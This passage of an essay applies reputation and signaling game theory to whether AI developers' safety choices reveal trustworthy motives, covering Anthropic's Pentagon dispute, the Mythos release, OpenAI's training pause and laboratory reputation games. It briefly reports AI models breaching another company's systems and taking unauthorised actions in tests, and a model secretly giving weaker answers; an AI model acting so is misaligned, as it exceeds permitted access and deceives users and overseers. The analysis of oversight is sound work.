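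The potential cost was far larger than the contract. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the company's executives told the court they expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue immediately, and that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. They also said the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. Anthropic was asking the court for urgent protection, so it had a reason to stress the harm. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers on 5 March that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. On 26 March the court suspended the government's measures.

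The legal risk has continued. The district court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation in September. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) describes that case as still open in November, after Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned prospective investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

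Anthropic also gained from the refusal. Fortune (2026) reported that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the following week, and that it became the top AI app in Apple's app store in more than 20 countries. OpenAI made its own Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic lost its contract, and faced a backlash. One-star reviews of its ChatGPT app rose by 775 percent in a day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Particle News put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $14 billion in February and $47 billion a few months later. The refusal may not have caused that growth, but the dispute didn't stop it.

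To judge Anthropic's motives, an observer should ask what an opportunist would have expected on 26 February, before any of this happened. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of annualised revenue, and an opportunist might have given it up to protect a brand built on safety. An opportunist might also have expected the government to back down, since its two threats contradicted each other, one treating Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) notes that the department accepted similar red lines in its deal with OpenAI. But Hegseth had already threatened to cut Anthropic off from the whole government, and nobody could be sure consumers would make up for the loss.

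Hegseth accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" for its refusal, and a department memorandum alleged that the company was using the negotiations for its own public relations. The court ruled on whether the government's response was legal, which doesn't settle what motivated Anthropic. But the court record contains evidence that Anthropic wasn't just seeking publicity. Amodei defended the restrictions in private emails over several weeks, in terms the judge found respectful, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company interested only in publicity would have had less reason to do this in private, although it might have expected the emails to come out.

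The refusal should therefore raise an observer's estimate of the probability that Anthropic is trustworthy. If a trustworthy developer would certainly have refused, and an opportunist with the same brand would have refused half the time, the estimate rises from 0.12 to 0.21. The increase should be smaller for an observer who thinks that some trustworthy developers would have accepted the department's terms.

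It is also unclear how far the evidence extends to other kinds of safety. Yoder observes that a cooperative act is less reassuring when the receiver doesn't know which issue motivated it. Anthropic gave up a customer over surveillance and weapons, but this is only indirect evidence of whether it would delay a dangerous model if a competitor were about to overtake it.

### The restricted release of Mythos

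In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The company had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*.

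Anthropic's main cost was the revenue it could have earned from a general release. The donations were a sunk cost, but a small one for a company of its size. Honouring the credits takes computing power, which may cost Anthropic much less than the credits' list price.

An opportunist would have had reasons to make the same choice. A public release followed by a wave of hacking could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. The restriction also advertised the model's power and gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to it. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic's two later models of this class cost about half as much to use as the Preview, so the company was charging a premium for the restricted model.

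Some developers suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and presented a business constraint as a safety decision. AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Safety Claims for Mythos Preview Face Developer Pushback* describes their argument that a staged release is a sensible way to control the cost of running a large model. This is plausible, since Particle News reports that customer demand had strained Anthropic's supply of computing power. But the danger could also be real. The software developer Simon Willison, who had no access to the model, found the security risks credible and thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

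The restriction was also short. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted the release with the company's position less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to deploy such models widely once it had better safeguards, and a company executive told Fortune (2026) that the company now had more confidence in its safeguards. The release was consistent with the original plan, but Anthropic gave up only about two months of general sales.

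One of the new safeguards also served Anthropic's commercial interests. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document. The safeguard might slow dangerous development, but it would also hinder competitors.

The restricted release is weak evidence in Anthropic's favour. If an opportunist would have restricted the model with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 1.25 and a prior of 0.12 rises to 0.15. The evidence would have been stronger if Anthropic had held the model back while a competitor was selling an equally powerful one to everybody.

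### OpenAI's training pause

In August 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had slowed its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It said it slowed training because its models had breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and because early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its safety framework.

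OpenAI said that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't put a figure on the loss. Its new monitoring system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. This is an instalment cost, and outsiders could learn more from it than from the two-week pause if they could verify that OpenAI keeps devoting that much computing power to monitoring. The hold on the largest run may also be more revealing than the pause, because OpenAI's losses grow the longer it waits while its competitors continue.

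Chief executive Sam Altman presented the slowdown as keeping an earlier promise, writing in a post quoted by SmarterX that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. But an opportunist would also have had strong reasons to pause. OpenAI had just learned that its models could break out of a test and attack another company, so continuing without better controls would have put its own systems and legal position at risk. US lawmakers were already promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

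OpenAI and Anthropic also had commercial reasons to look careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic disclosed its own pause of several weeks after its models had also taken unauthorised actions. In Nolan's reading, the two companies appeared to be competing to show the most concern for safety without slowing down enough to lose customers. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter calling for a way to slow frontier development if needed, so even an opportunistic developer would have had a reason to look careful if it wanted to keep its staff.

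If an opportunist would have paused with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1.11, and the pause is no stronger evidence than the ten routine releases in the earlier example. An observer can reasonably think slightly better of OpenAI's motives because of the pause, but worse of its ability to control its models because of the breach. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the runs, including training runs, in which models could use tools.

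A pause before any incident would have been more informative, since an opportunist would have had less reason to order one. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but urged the industry to act proactively next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions. A rule announced in advance would constrain a developer, and outsiders could check whether the developer stopped when required, even if stopping was expensive and no accident had yet forced it to.

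## When imitation makes a clean record uninformative

In a pooling equilibrium, opportunists copy trustworthy developers exactly, so a safe act reveals nothing about whether a developer is trustworthy. Kreps and Wilson borrowed the term from the economics of insurance, and their chain-store model shows how long the mimicry lasts and how it begins to fail. The same calculation works for a regulator who must repeatedly decide whether to trust a developer. It gives an exact answer, while the theorem about tit-for-tat gave only loose bounds.

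### Solving the repeated trust game

Suppose a regulator and a developer play the trust game for a fixed number of rounds that both know in advance. In each round, the regulator gains 1 if it trusts the developer and the developer honours that trust by acting safely. It loses L if the developer exploits its trust, and gets 0 if it withholds trust. An opportunistic developer earns 1 by honouring trust, 2 by exploiting it and 0 when the regulator withholds it. A trustworthy developer always honours trust. The regulator sees what the developer does, and neither side discounts the future.

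Trusting is worthwhile if the probability of safe conduct is at least

t = L/(1 + L).

If a failure does three times as much harm as a success does good, t is 0.75. Let p be the developer's reputation and k the number of rounds left, including the current one. Backward induction then gives the solution.

1. In the last round an opportunist exploits trust, because nothing follows. Only a trustworthy developer acts safely, so the regulator trusts if p is at least t.

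2. With two rounds left, an opportunist can exploit trust now and earn 2, or honour it now and exploit it in the last round, which earns 3. If p is already at least t, the regulator will trust again after a safe round, so the opportunist honours trust for certain.

3. If p is below t with two rounds left, the opportunist has to randomise. If it always honoured trust, a safe round would leave p unchanged and the regulator would withhold trust in the last round, so exploiting now would have been better. If it always exploited trust, a safe round would prove the developer trustworthy, and the opportunist would do better by copying it. In equilibrium it honours trust just often enough that a safe round raises its reputation to exactly t. By Bayes' rule, the overall probability of a safe round is then p/t. The regulator trusts if this is at least t, or in other words if p is at least t².

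4. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With k rounds left, the regulator trusts if p is at least t^k, and the opportunist honours trust for certain if p is at least t^(k−1). Below that level, it honours trust with probability

p(1 − t^(k−1)) / ((1 − p)t^(k−1)),

and a safe round raises its reputation to t^(k−1).

When p is exactly t^k, the regulator is indifferent between trusting and not trusting. It then trusts half the time, which makes the opportunist indifferent too, because exploiting trust earns 2 now, while honouring it earns 1 now and a 50% chance of 2 in the next round.

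In Kreps and Wilson's game, an entrant's profit from unopposed entry replaces t, and the formula for the weak monopolist's behaviour is the same. They show that their solution is essentially the only sequential equilibrium in which a fight never lowers the monopolist's reputation for strength. They also find that it makes no difference whether the monopolist faces a series of entrants or one entrant many times. Facing one regulator or many makes no difference in the trust game either, because once a regulator reaches the rounds in which it is indifferent, it gains nothing on average from the later ones.

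A competitor who doubts the monopolist's strength tests it by entering the market, but a regulator who doubts the developer withholds trust and learns nothing. The developer's reputation then stays the same while the reputation it needs to be trusted rises each round, so the regulator never trusts it again. For the same reason, a developer whose reputation starts below what the first round requires never gets the chance to build a record.

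### A record of 30 rounds

With L = 3 and 30 rounds, a prior of 0.12 lies between t⁸ (about 0.10) and t⁷ (about 0.13). An opportunist is therefore certain to honour trust while at least nine rounds remain, which covers the first 22. The table shows the record of a developer that acts safely whenever the regulator trusts it.

| Round | Reputation before | Chance that the regulator trusts | Chance that an opportunist honours trust | Reputation after a safe round |
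|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 22 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 23 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 26 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 27 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 28 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 29 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

After 22 clean rounds, the regulator has learned nothing about the developer's motives. If it keeps trusting the developer, the next seven safe rounds raise the developer's reputation from 0.12 to 0.75, because an opportunist would behave safely in all seven less than 5 percent of the time. Even then, one in four developers with that record is an opportunist that will exploit the regulator's trust in the last round.

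This is bad for a trustworthy developer. From round 24 onwards, the regulator trusts it with probability 1/2 in each round, and a single refusal to trust it ends the relationship, so the regulator trusts it through round 30 in only one game out of 128.

The regulator expects to gain about 22.6 over the whole game. It gains 22 of this in the rounds where it learns nothing and 0.6 in round 23. After that, the risk of exploitation cancels the expected benefit of trust. Reputation therefore disciplines conduct most effectively in the rounds where the regulator learns least from the record.

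Other models share this pattern. Camerer and Weigelt's *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* applies the theory to an eight-round lending game, where it predicts that dishonest borrowers will repay at first and default more and more often towards the end. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models people who earn trust by giving accurate information or useful service, and describes when they benefit from exploiting that trust. The model in *Gradualism in a Principal Agent Interaction* (2021) implies that someone who must rely on an agent should begin with small stakes and raise them gradually. Smaller initial stakes give the agent a stronger incentive to protect its reputation. But this method works by making the reputation change slowly, so better conduct again comes with slower learning.

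In the trust game, the danger is greatest near the end because both sides know when the end will come. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* describes conditions under which a reputation instead takes time to begin to work. Under those conditions, borrowers with short records have the worst incentives and are the most likely to need restrictive loan terms or extra monitoring. If AI developers are like these borrowers, a regulator should worry most about newcomers.

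Another assumption is that a trustworthy developer is never tempted. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2019) drops this assumption. In its model, every type of seller gains from betraying buyers, and buyers don't know how much. The most a patient seller can earn depends on the smallest temptation buyers think possible, not on how probable they think it is. A reputation can therefore still be valuable when nobody is incorruptible, even if buyers see only a slim chance that the seller is weakly tempted.

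### Larger losses

The number of rounds needed grows quickly with the possible loss. Suppose a failure would do 999 times as much harm as a success does good, so that t is 0.999, and the prior is 0.05. The regulator will trust in the first round only if 0.999^N is at most 0.05, where N is the total number of rounds, so the game must last about 2,995 rounds. A developer that released a major system every month would take almost 250 years to complete them. In a game of 30 rounds, the regulator would have to be 97 percent sure of the developer before trusting it once.

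The 1982 results are famous for showing that a tiny doubt about the monopolist can be enough to deter entry. In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, entrants stay out when they see a one in a thousand chance that the monopolist is strong, provided more than ten rounds remain. But a 50 percent chance of a fight is enough to keep those entrants out. A tiny doubt does little for a regulator who needs 99.9 percent assurance of safe conduct in every round, unless the relationship will be extremely long.

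A very long relationship doesn't make the early record informative either. In a game of 10,000 rounds with these numbers, an opportunist always acts safely in the first 7,005 rounds, so the developer's reputation stays at 0.05. After that, each safe round raises it by about 0.1% of its current level.

### The power shift argument

So far, an opportunist has gained the same amount from exploitation in every round. But an AI developer may gain far more by misusing a later system than it could gain today. Suppose an opportunist gains 1,000 from exploitation in the last of the 30 rounds and 2 in each of the others. With two rounds left, it will behave well if it sees more than a one in a thousand chance that the regulator will trust it in the last round. The regulator can therefore keep the late rounds informative only by almost never trusting developers in the last round, even those with perfect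 records.

Patell and Guest analyse this problem for states, using an adapted model of how states signal before a war. One state is about to gain an overwhelming military advantage from AI. It is either aggressive or restrained, and a restrained state gains nothing from crushing its rival. The state can first pay a sunk cost to show good intentions. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war before the advantage arrives.

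Suppose war would leave the first state 10 worse off, and an aggressive state would gain 100 by crushing its rival. A restrained state will sacrifice up to 10 to avoid war, while an aggressive state will sacrifice up to 110, because avoiding war also preserves its chance to gain the 100. An aggressive state will therefore match any sacrifice a restrained one is willing to make. In Spence's job market model, education separates workers because the more productive ones sacrifice less to get it. Here both types sacrifice the same amount to send the signal, and the aggressive type has more to gain from sending it.

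Patell and Guest prove that no sunk cost can separate the two types in this model. The proof still holds if the aggressive state would be worse off not using its advantage. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the state incurs them whatever it does with its advantage.

A penalty that falls only on exploitation can work if it exceeds 100, because even an aggressive state then holds back. The rival can feel safe, although it still doesn't know which type it faces. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties could be large enough. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may no longer have the power to. Even a deposit that is enormous by today's standards could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed.

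Part of the argument also applies to companies. An opportunistic developer that expects its later systems to be much more valuable may find it worthwhile to fund a large safety department or delay a product for months.

Other parts of the model apply poorly to companies. A state with overwhelming power could escape punishment, but a company normally remains subject to courts and can still lose customers, staff or access to computer chips. A regulator can also refuse approval without starting anything as destructive as a war, so it has less need to trust a developer's good intentions. Finally, the model assumes that the state is certain to gain its advantage. A company may lose to a competitor or run out of money, which gives an opportunistic one a reason to take a smaller gain while it can.

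The argument applies in full to a company only if the company expects its systems to put it beyond the reach of the law. Patell and Guest consider it speculative that even a state could gain an overwhelming advantage, and they think a state can demonstrate restraint more easily when its rival is unsure whether such an advantage is possible or whether the state wants to use it. They focus on governments because the military would carry out the acts that rivals fear, but they add that governments may buy the relevant systems from companies and that foreign officials may see a company's capabilities as an extension of its country's power.

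### How AI makes imitation cheaper

AI can make signals easier to copy. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models job applicants who use AI tools to write their applications. Employers see the application but not how the applicant produced it. The tools save weaker applicants more effort than they save stronger ones, which reduces the difference in effort that made a good application informative.

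Suppose each unit of quality in a cover letter takes a weak applicant 2 units of effort and a strong applicant 1, and being thought strong instead of weak is worth 1 unit of effort to any applicant. Without AI, strong applicants can submit letters of quality 0.5. Matching them would take a weak applicant 1 unit of effort, which cancels out the benefit, so the employer can tell from the letters who is strong.

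Suppose an AI tool becomes available for a subscription fee of 0.3, with no charge for use. With the tool, each unit of quality takes 0.5 in effort for a weak applicant and 0.4 for a strong one. A weak applicant finds the fee worthwhile for any letter of quality 0.2 or more, while a strong applicant saves less per unit and subscribes only from 0.5. Between 0.2 and 0.5, an extra unit of quality therefore takes a weak applicant with the tool half as much effort as a strong applicant without it, so a letter slightly better than 0.2 is no sign of strength. To regain the cost advantage they had at 0.2, a strong applicant would have to raise the quality to 2, which would add 0.9 in fee and effort combined.

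If 60 percent of applicants are strong and everyone submits a letter of quality 0.2, the employer learns nothing from the letters and each applicant gets an assessment worth 0.6. A strong applicant would gain only 0.4 more by proving its strength, which is less than the extra 0.9 it would have to spend. A weak applicant spends 0.4 on the letter and is still better off submitting it.

This illustrates Vaccari's two conditions for full pooling: weak applicants must find the shared signal worth sending, and strong applicants must find it not worthwhile to stand out. If the first condition fails, partial pooling may still occur, where some weak applicants copy the strong ones and the rest reveal themselves, much as opportunists do in the late rounds of the trust game.

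Employers can also ask for evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. If they have spare capacity for trials, a strong applicant can show their ability by doing a little more trial work than the others. Strong and weak applicants can therefore remain indistinguishable (full pooling) only when all of them already do as much as the employer allows. With enough capacity, trials alone separate strong applicants from weak ones.

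A moderate increase in capacity can leave an employer knowing less, because the companies selling AI tools respond to it. In one of Vaccari's examples, 95 percent of applicants are strong. When the minimum capacity for trials is zero, the AI provider does best by selling to strong applicants, and the signals reveal everyone's ability. When an outside rule sets the minimum at 0.9, just short of the level that guarantees the employer can tell strong applicants from weak ones, the provider earns more by helping weak applicants blend in, so the employer learns less. An employer that foresaw this would not voluntarily pay for the extra capacity.

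Vaccari writes about applicants' ability, not developers' motives, but the reasoning applies to some of what developers publish. If AI can draft a thorough safety report in an afternoon, the report's length and polish are weaker evidence of how seriously the developer takes safety. A test that outside experts supervise remains harder to imitate. Delaying a profitable release also costs a developer as much as before, so regulators should rely more on conduct as documents become easier to produce.

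### Learning from a developer that may be imitating

An opportunist that imitates a trustworthy developer still acts safely while the imitation lasts. The regulator in the 30-round example benefits from this even though it learns nothing. If it only needs safe conduct until it has better inspection methods or stronger legal powers, it may not need to know the developer's motives. Imitation becomes a problem when the last round is much more dangerous than the others. If each safe round brings a benefit of 1 and a failure in the last round does harm of 1,000, the benefit of 29 safe rounds offsets little of that harm.

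A developer can reveal its type before then if it is tempted by a gain worth more than its reputation. In round 10 of the example, an opportunist that keeps imitating expects to earn 15 from that round onwards, or 22 if a safe choice would convince the regulator completely. A single unsafe act must therefore be worth more than 15 to tempt any opportunist, and more than 22 to tempt them all.

A regulator with a prior of 0.12 who saw such a temptation coming would withhold trust in that round, because the developer would probably exploit that trust. The regulator can still learn from a temptation by finding out afterwards that the developer resisted it, or by arranging a case in which the developer has much to gain and the public has little to lose. *Collateral and Reputation* (2025) describes how such a temptation can arise by chance in lending. If a borrower repays a loan even though the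 asset pledged as security has fallen in price, lenders take this as a sign of honesty.

Unannounced tests can reveal a developer's motives when they check conduct that the developer thinks nobody will see. Suppose that in round 10 an opportunist can save 1 by skipping a minor duty, such as keeping a full log of its safety tests, and would lose its future earnings of 14 if the regulator found out. It will skip the duty if it thinks the chance of discovery is below one in 14. If it expects more frequent checks, it will keep the log, and the checks will find no violation. A regulator who wants to learn about motives therefore has to check more often than the developer expects.

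Imitation limits what ordinary monitoring can reveal but doesn't make it useless. *Monitoring and Reputation* (1991) describes new borrowers who start with banks that monitor them and may later borrow directly from the market. A borrower's record with the bank helps predict what it will do when nobody is monitoring. The record is evidence of the borrower's type only if some bad borrowers fail even while the bank is monitoring them.

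Persistent testing can have the same effect even when the developer expects it. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the monopolist is also unsure about the entrant, which may be strong, meaning that it gains from entering even if the monopolist fights. A weak monopolist can no longer count on deterring the entrant cheaply, and each further fight costs money. In the continuous-time version of the model, every weak player gives in before the end, so two strong players each learn that the other is strong while there is still time to use the knowledge. A regulator willing to keep making burdensome demands of a developer could learn from its responses in a similar way, but only if the burden is more than an opportunist can bear.

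Kreps and Wilson also admit that pooling arose easily in their models because each player had only two possible actions. When developers can choose among many levels of caution, a trustworthy one may be able to take more precautions than an opportunist is willing to match. If the future prize is large enough, the trustworthy developer loses this advantage because the opportunist will match almost any level of caution.

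Reducing the gain from later misuse makes present conduct more informative. Suppose an opportunist can gain 50 by cutting corners today, or keep its record clean for a chance to gain 1,000 by misusing a later system. It will wait if it thinks the chance is better than 5 percent. If the later gain is only 100, it will wait only if it thinks the chance is better than 50 percent, so more opportunists will reveal themselves now, while their systems are less dangerous. A regulator could reduce the later gain by approving a powerful system in stages and keeping the power to withdraw approval at each stage. If these controls removed all the gain from misuse, an opportunist would have no reason to misuse the system. Its record would still not reveal its motives, but the regulator would no longer depend on them.

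## How people behave in laboratory reputation games

Economists have tested the prediction that players behave well early and exploit trust late by paying people, mostly students, to play reputation games. The experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows which players would profit from exploiting trust, whereas a regulator has to guess this about a developer.

### The lending game

In Camerer and Weigelt's experiment, a borrower faced eight lenders in turn, and each lender knew how the borrower had treated the earlier ones. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for one version, in an experimental currency. A lender earned 40 from a repaid loan, lost 100 on a default and earned 10 by not lending. An ordinary borrower earned 60 by repaying, 150 by defaulting and 10 without a loan. One borrower in three had payoffs that made repaying the better choice.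 Everyone knew this proportion, but lenders couldn't tell which kind of borrower they faced. Subjects played the eight-round game dozens of times.

With these payoffs, lending is worthwhile if the probability of repayment is at least 11/14, or about 0.79. The solution of the trust game predicts that an ordinary borrower will always repay in the first three rounds, repay with probability 0.8 in round 4 and 0.44 in round 7, and default in round 8.

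The overall pattern matched the theory. Defaults became more frequent in almost every successive round, and lending rates were often close to those predicted. But ordinary borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than the theory predicted. Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders brought a "homemade prior", a belief that about 17 percent of ordinary borrowers would act as if they preferred to repay. This would raise the lenders' initial probability that a borrower would act this way from 33 to 44 percent, and ordinary borrowers should then always repay for one more round. The estimate was also close to 17 percent in sessions where one borrower in ten preferred to repay, and in sessions where none did and lenders had no reason to think that any might.

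The 17 percent figure is less reliable than this agreement suggests, because Camerer and Weigelt calculated it from only the first round in which many borrowers defaulted. Schmidt re-estimated the model from all the rounds, allowing some moves to be random. For the sessions without any borrowers who preferred to repay, the equilibrium with no homemade prior fit the data no better than assuming that every move was a coin toss. Adding a homemade prior reduced the estimated share of random moves to 48 percent in the first third of the games and 19 percent in the last third. But the best-fitting size of the homemade prior differed across experimental designs.

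Lenders also did not update their beliefs as the theory requires. Some lent to borrowers who had defaulted, although in the theory a default proves that the borrower is an opportunist. Schmidt shows that such lending can be reasonable if people sometimes make mistakes. A lender may then forgive one default by a borrower with a good reputation, but not by one with a poor reputation.

### A prediction that failed

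The theory makes the odd prediction that lenders should lend less often in the later rounds if defaulting becomes less profitable. In those rounds, each side should randomise so as to keep the other indifferent between its two choices. How often an ordinary borrower repays should therefore depend on the lenders' payoffs, and the borrower's own payoff from defaulting should affect only how often lenders lend. With the payoffs above, they should lend 64 percent of the time after a repayment, but only 44 percent of the time if a default earned the borrower 100 instead of 150.

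Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, tested this in a six-round version with the same lender throughout. With Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs, they got similar results. When they reduced the payoff from defaulting, subjects responded systematically, but in the opposite direction to the prediction. A homemade prior could not explain this response either.

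Jung, Kagel and Levin found similarly mixed results in the chain-store game. According to Schmidt, their monopolists built reputations even in sessions with no strong monopolists, but subjects kept departing from the equilibrium in ways that a homemade prior would not explain.

The experiments support the general pattern of early good conduct and later exploitation, but not the exact probabilities. The exact probabilities calculated for a regulator and a developer are unreliable for the same reason. A real developer can't be expected to follow the schedule in the 30-round example. Reducing the gain from misconduct may also change an opportunist's behaviour in the rounds where, in theory, it randomises, even though the theory predicts no change.

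### Beliefs about the other player

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller varied subjects' uncertainty about whether the other player followed tit-for-tat, which is the uncertainty behind the 1982 theorem. One group of 14 subjects played 20 games of ten rounds, changing partners after each game. Subjects in two other groups knew they had a chance of playing a computer that followed tit-for-tat instead, 50 percent in one group and 0.1 percent in the other. A fourth group played 200 rounds and changed partners after each one, so nobody could build a reputation.

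According to a summary by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cooperation was highest in the group with a 50 percent chance of facing the computer and lowest in the group that changed partners every round. By the end of the session, more than 60 percent of subjects in each of the other three groups cooperated in round 1, and more than half did so for at least six rounds. Fewer than 10 percent cooperated in round 10. This fits the theorem well, since subjects cooperated more when they had more reason to expect a tit-for-tat partner.

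The theorem doesn't require a cooperative player to exist, but some of Andreoni and Miller's subjects cooperated even when they would never meet the same partner again, and some still did so after 200 rounds. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the population included a significant number of altruists and that cooperative reputations were "well-deserved". In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked subjects what they expected their partners to do, and found the answers generally accurate, with some systematic errors. Predicting the next move correctly on average is easier than predicting from past moves what someone will do in the last round.

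Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, were more sceptical of the theorem. They compared one-off games with ten-round games, which 30 subjects played twice. Subjects cooperated more in the ten-round games, but cooperation declined more slowly than the theorem predicts, and most individuals did not follow the predicted pattern. Cooper and colleagues estimated that 12 to 13 percent of their subjects were altruists.

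Repeated games can also produce more cooperation without any opportunist building a reputation. Suppose some people like to cooperate, but not enough to risk being exploited in a one-off game. In a longer game, they can risk cooperating once and continue only if their partner cooperates too. Cooperation rises because more of these altruists act on their preferences, while the opportunists defect from the start. In that case, early good conduct is evidence of a player's motives. Cooper and colleagues found that neither altruism nor reputation-building could explain all of their results.

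### What players learn

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people learn to defect sooner. Selten and Stoecker had subjects play 25 games of ten rounds, and estimated that the round in which players intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the last. But in Andreoni and Miller's first group, the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 to 5.5 as players gained experience.

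Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with a total of 340 subjects and then ran their own with 212 students at New York University. The students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each game. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 51 points and mutual defection 39. With the "easy" payoffs, a player who defected on a cooperator got 63 points and the cooperator got 22. With the "difficult" payoffs, the defector got 87 and the cooperator got 5.

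Backward induction predicts defection in every round of all four versions. Embrey and colleagues instead compared two simple plans: defecting throughout, or cooperating until the other player defects. The second is the better plan if the probability that the other player also follows it is above

l/(H − 1 + l − g),

where H is the number of rounds, g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both g and l are multiples of the 12 points that each player gains from mutual cooperation. The table gives this probability for each version, along with the share of subjects who cooperated in games 16 to 30.

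| Version | Probability needed | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% |

The two middle versions need the same probability, and their round 1 cooperation rates were not statistically different. Longer games therefore seem to encourage cooperation because there is more to gain from it, not because people find it harder to reason backwards through more rounds.

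The last row shows that a student's cooperation at the start revealed almost nothing about what the student would do at the end. At most 3.4 percent of those who cooperated in round 1 also cooperated in the last round, and the share was that high only if everyone who cooperated in the last round had also cooperated in round 1.

Embrey and colleagues explain the earlier disagreement by separating two kinds of learning. At first, many subjects switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With experience, most learned to cooperate until a chosen round and then defect for the rest of the game, which made early defections rarer. They also learned to choose an earlier round for the switch. In the easy eight-round version, the most common round for cooperation to break down became about one round earlier for every ten games played.

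This second kind of learning is slow. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and used it to simulate many more games. In the easy eight-round version, some cooperation remained after 1,000 games but was still declining. Removing the most cooperative subjects had only a limited effect on how fast cooperation declined, so altruists may not be the main reason cooperation lasts. The simulated subjects also changed their beliefs about other players from one game to the next, whereas the 1982 theorem assumes that everyone understands the equilibrium from the start.

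Mao and colleagues tested the effect of long experience by having 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Players began to defect earlier in the games, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 percent never defected first, even when this cost them a significant amount. A population can evidently contain many people who are trustworthy in this limited sense, while others imitate them until near the end of a game.

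### Records and rising stakes

Cox and colleagues came closest to testing how people use a track record. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, one player moved first in each round and could see how the second player had behaved in an earlier experiment. Revealing this history increased cooperation, although it should have had the opposite effect if cooperation depends on doubt about the second player's type. Cox and colleagues explain this with a model in which players decide how long to cooperate based on simple beliefs about their partner's plan, without considering how the partner is reasoning about them. People may therefore give a good record more weight than the theory justifies, and an opportunistic developer would benefit if a regulator did the same.

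A regulator who expects AI systems to become more dangerous needs to know how people behave when the stakes rise. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had subjects play two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and varied how a fixed total of money was split between the rounds. Their model assumes that people differ in how much they like to cooperate. It predicts that a larger second round encourages cooperation in the first, because a player has more to gain from appearing cooperative. Beyond a certain point, however, increasing the size of the second round also makes defection more likely after mutual cooperation in the first. The model predicts the highest earnings when the second round is worth one and a half to two times as much as the first, and the experiment confirmed that starting small is best. This supports raising the stakes gradually, but a system that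 could do 100 times as much harm as the last one would be an increase far outside that range.

### From students to companies

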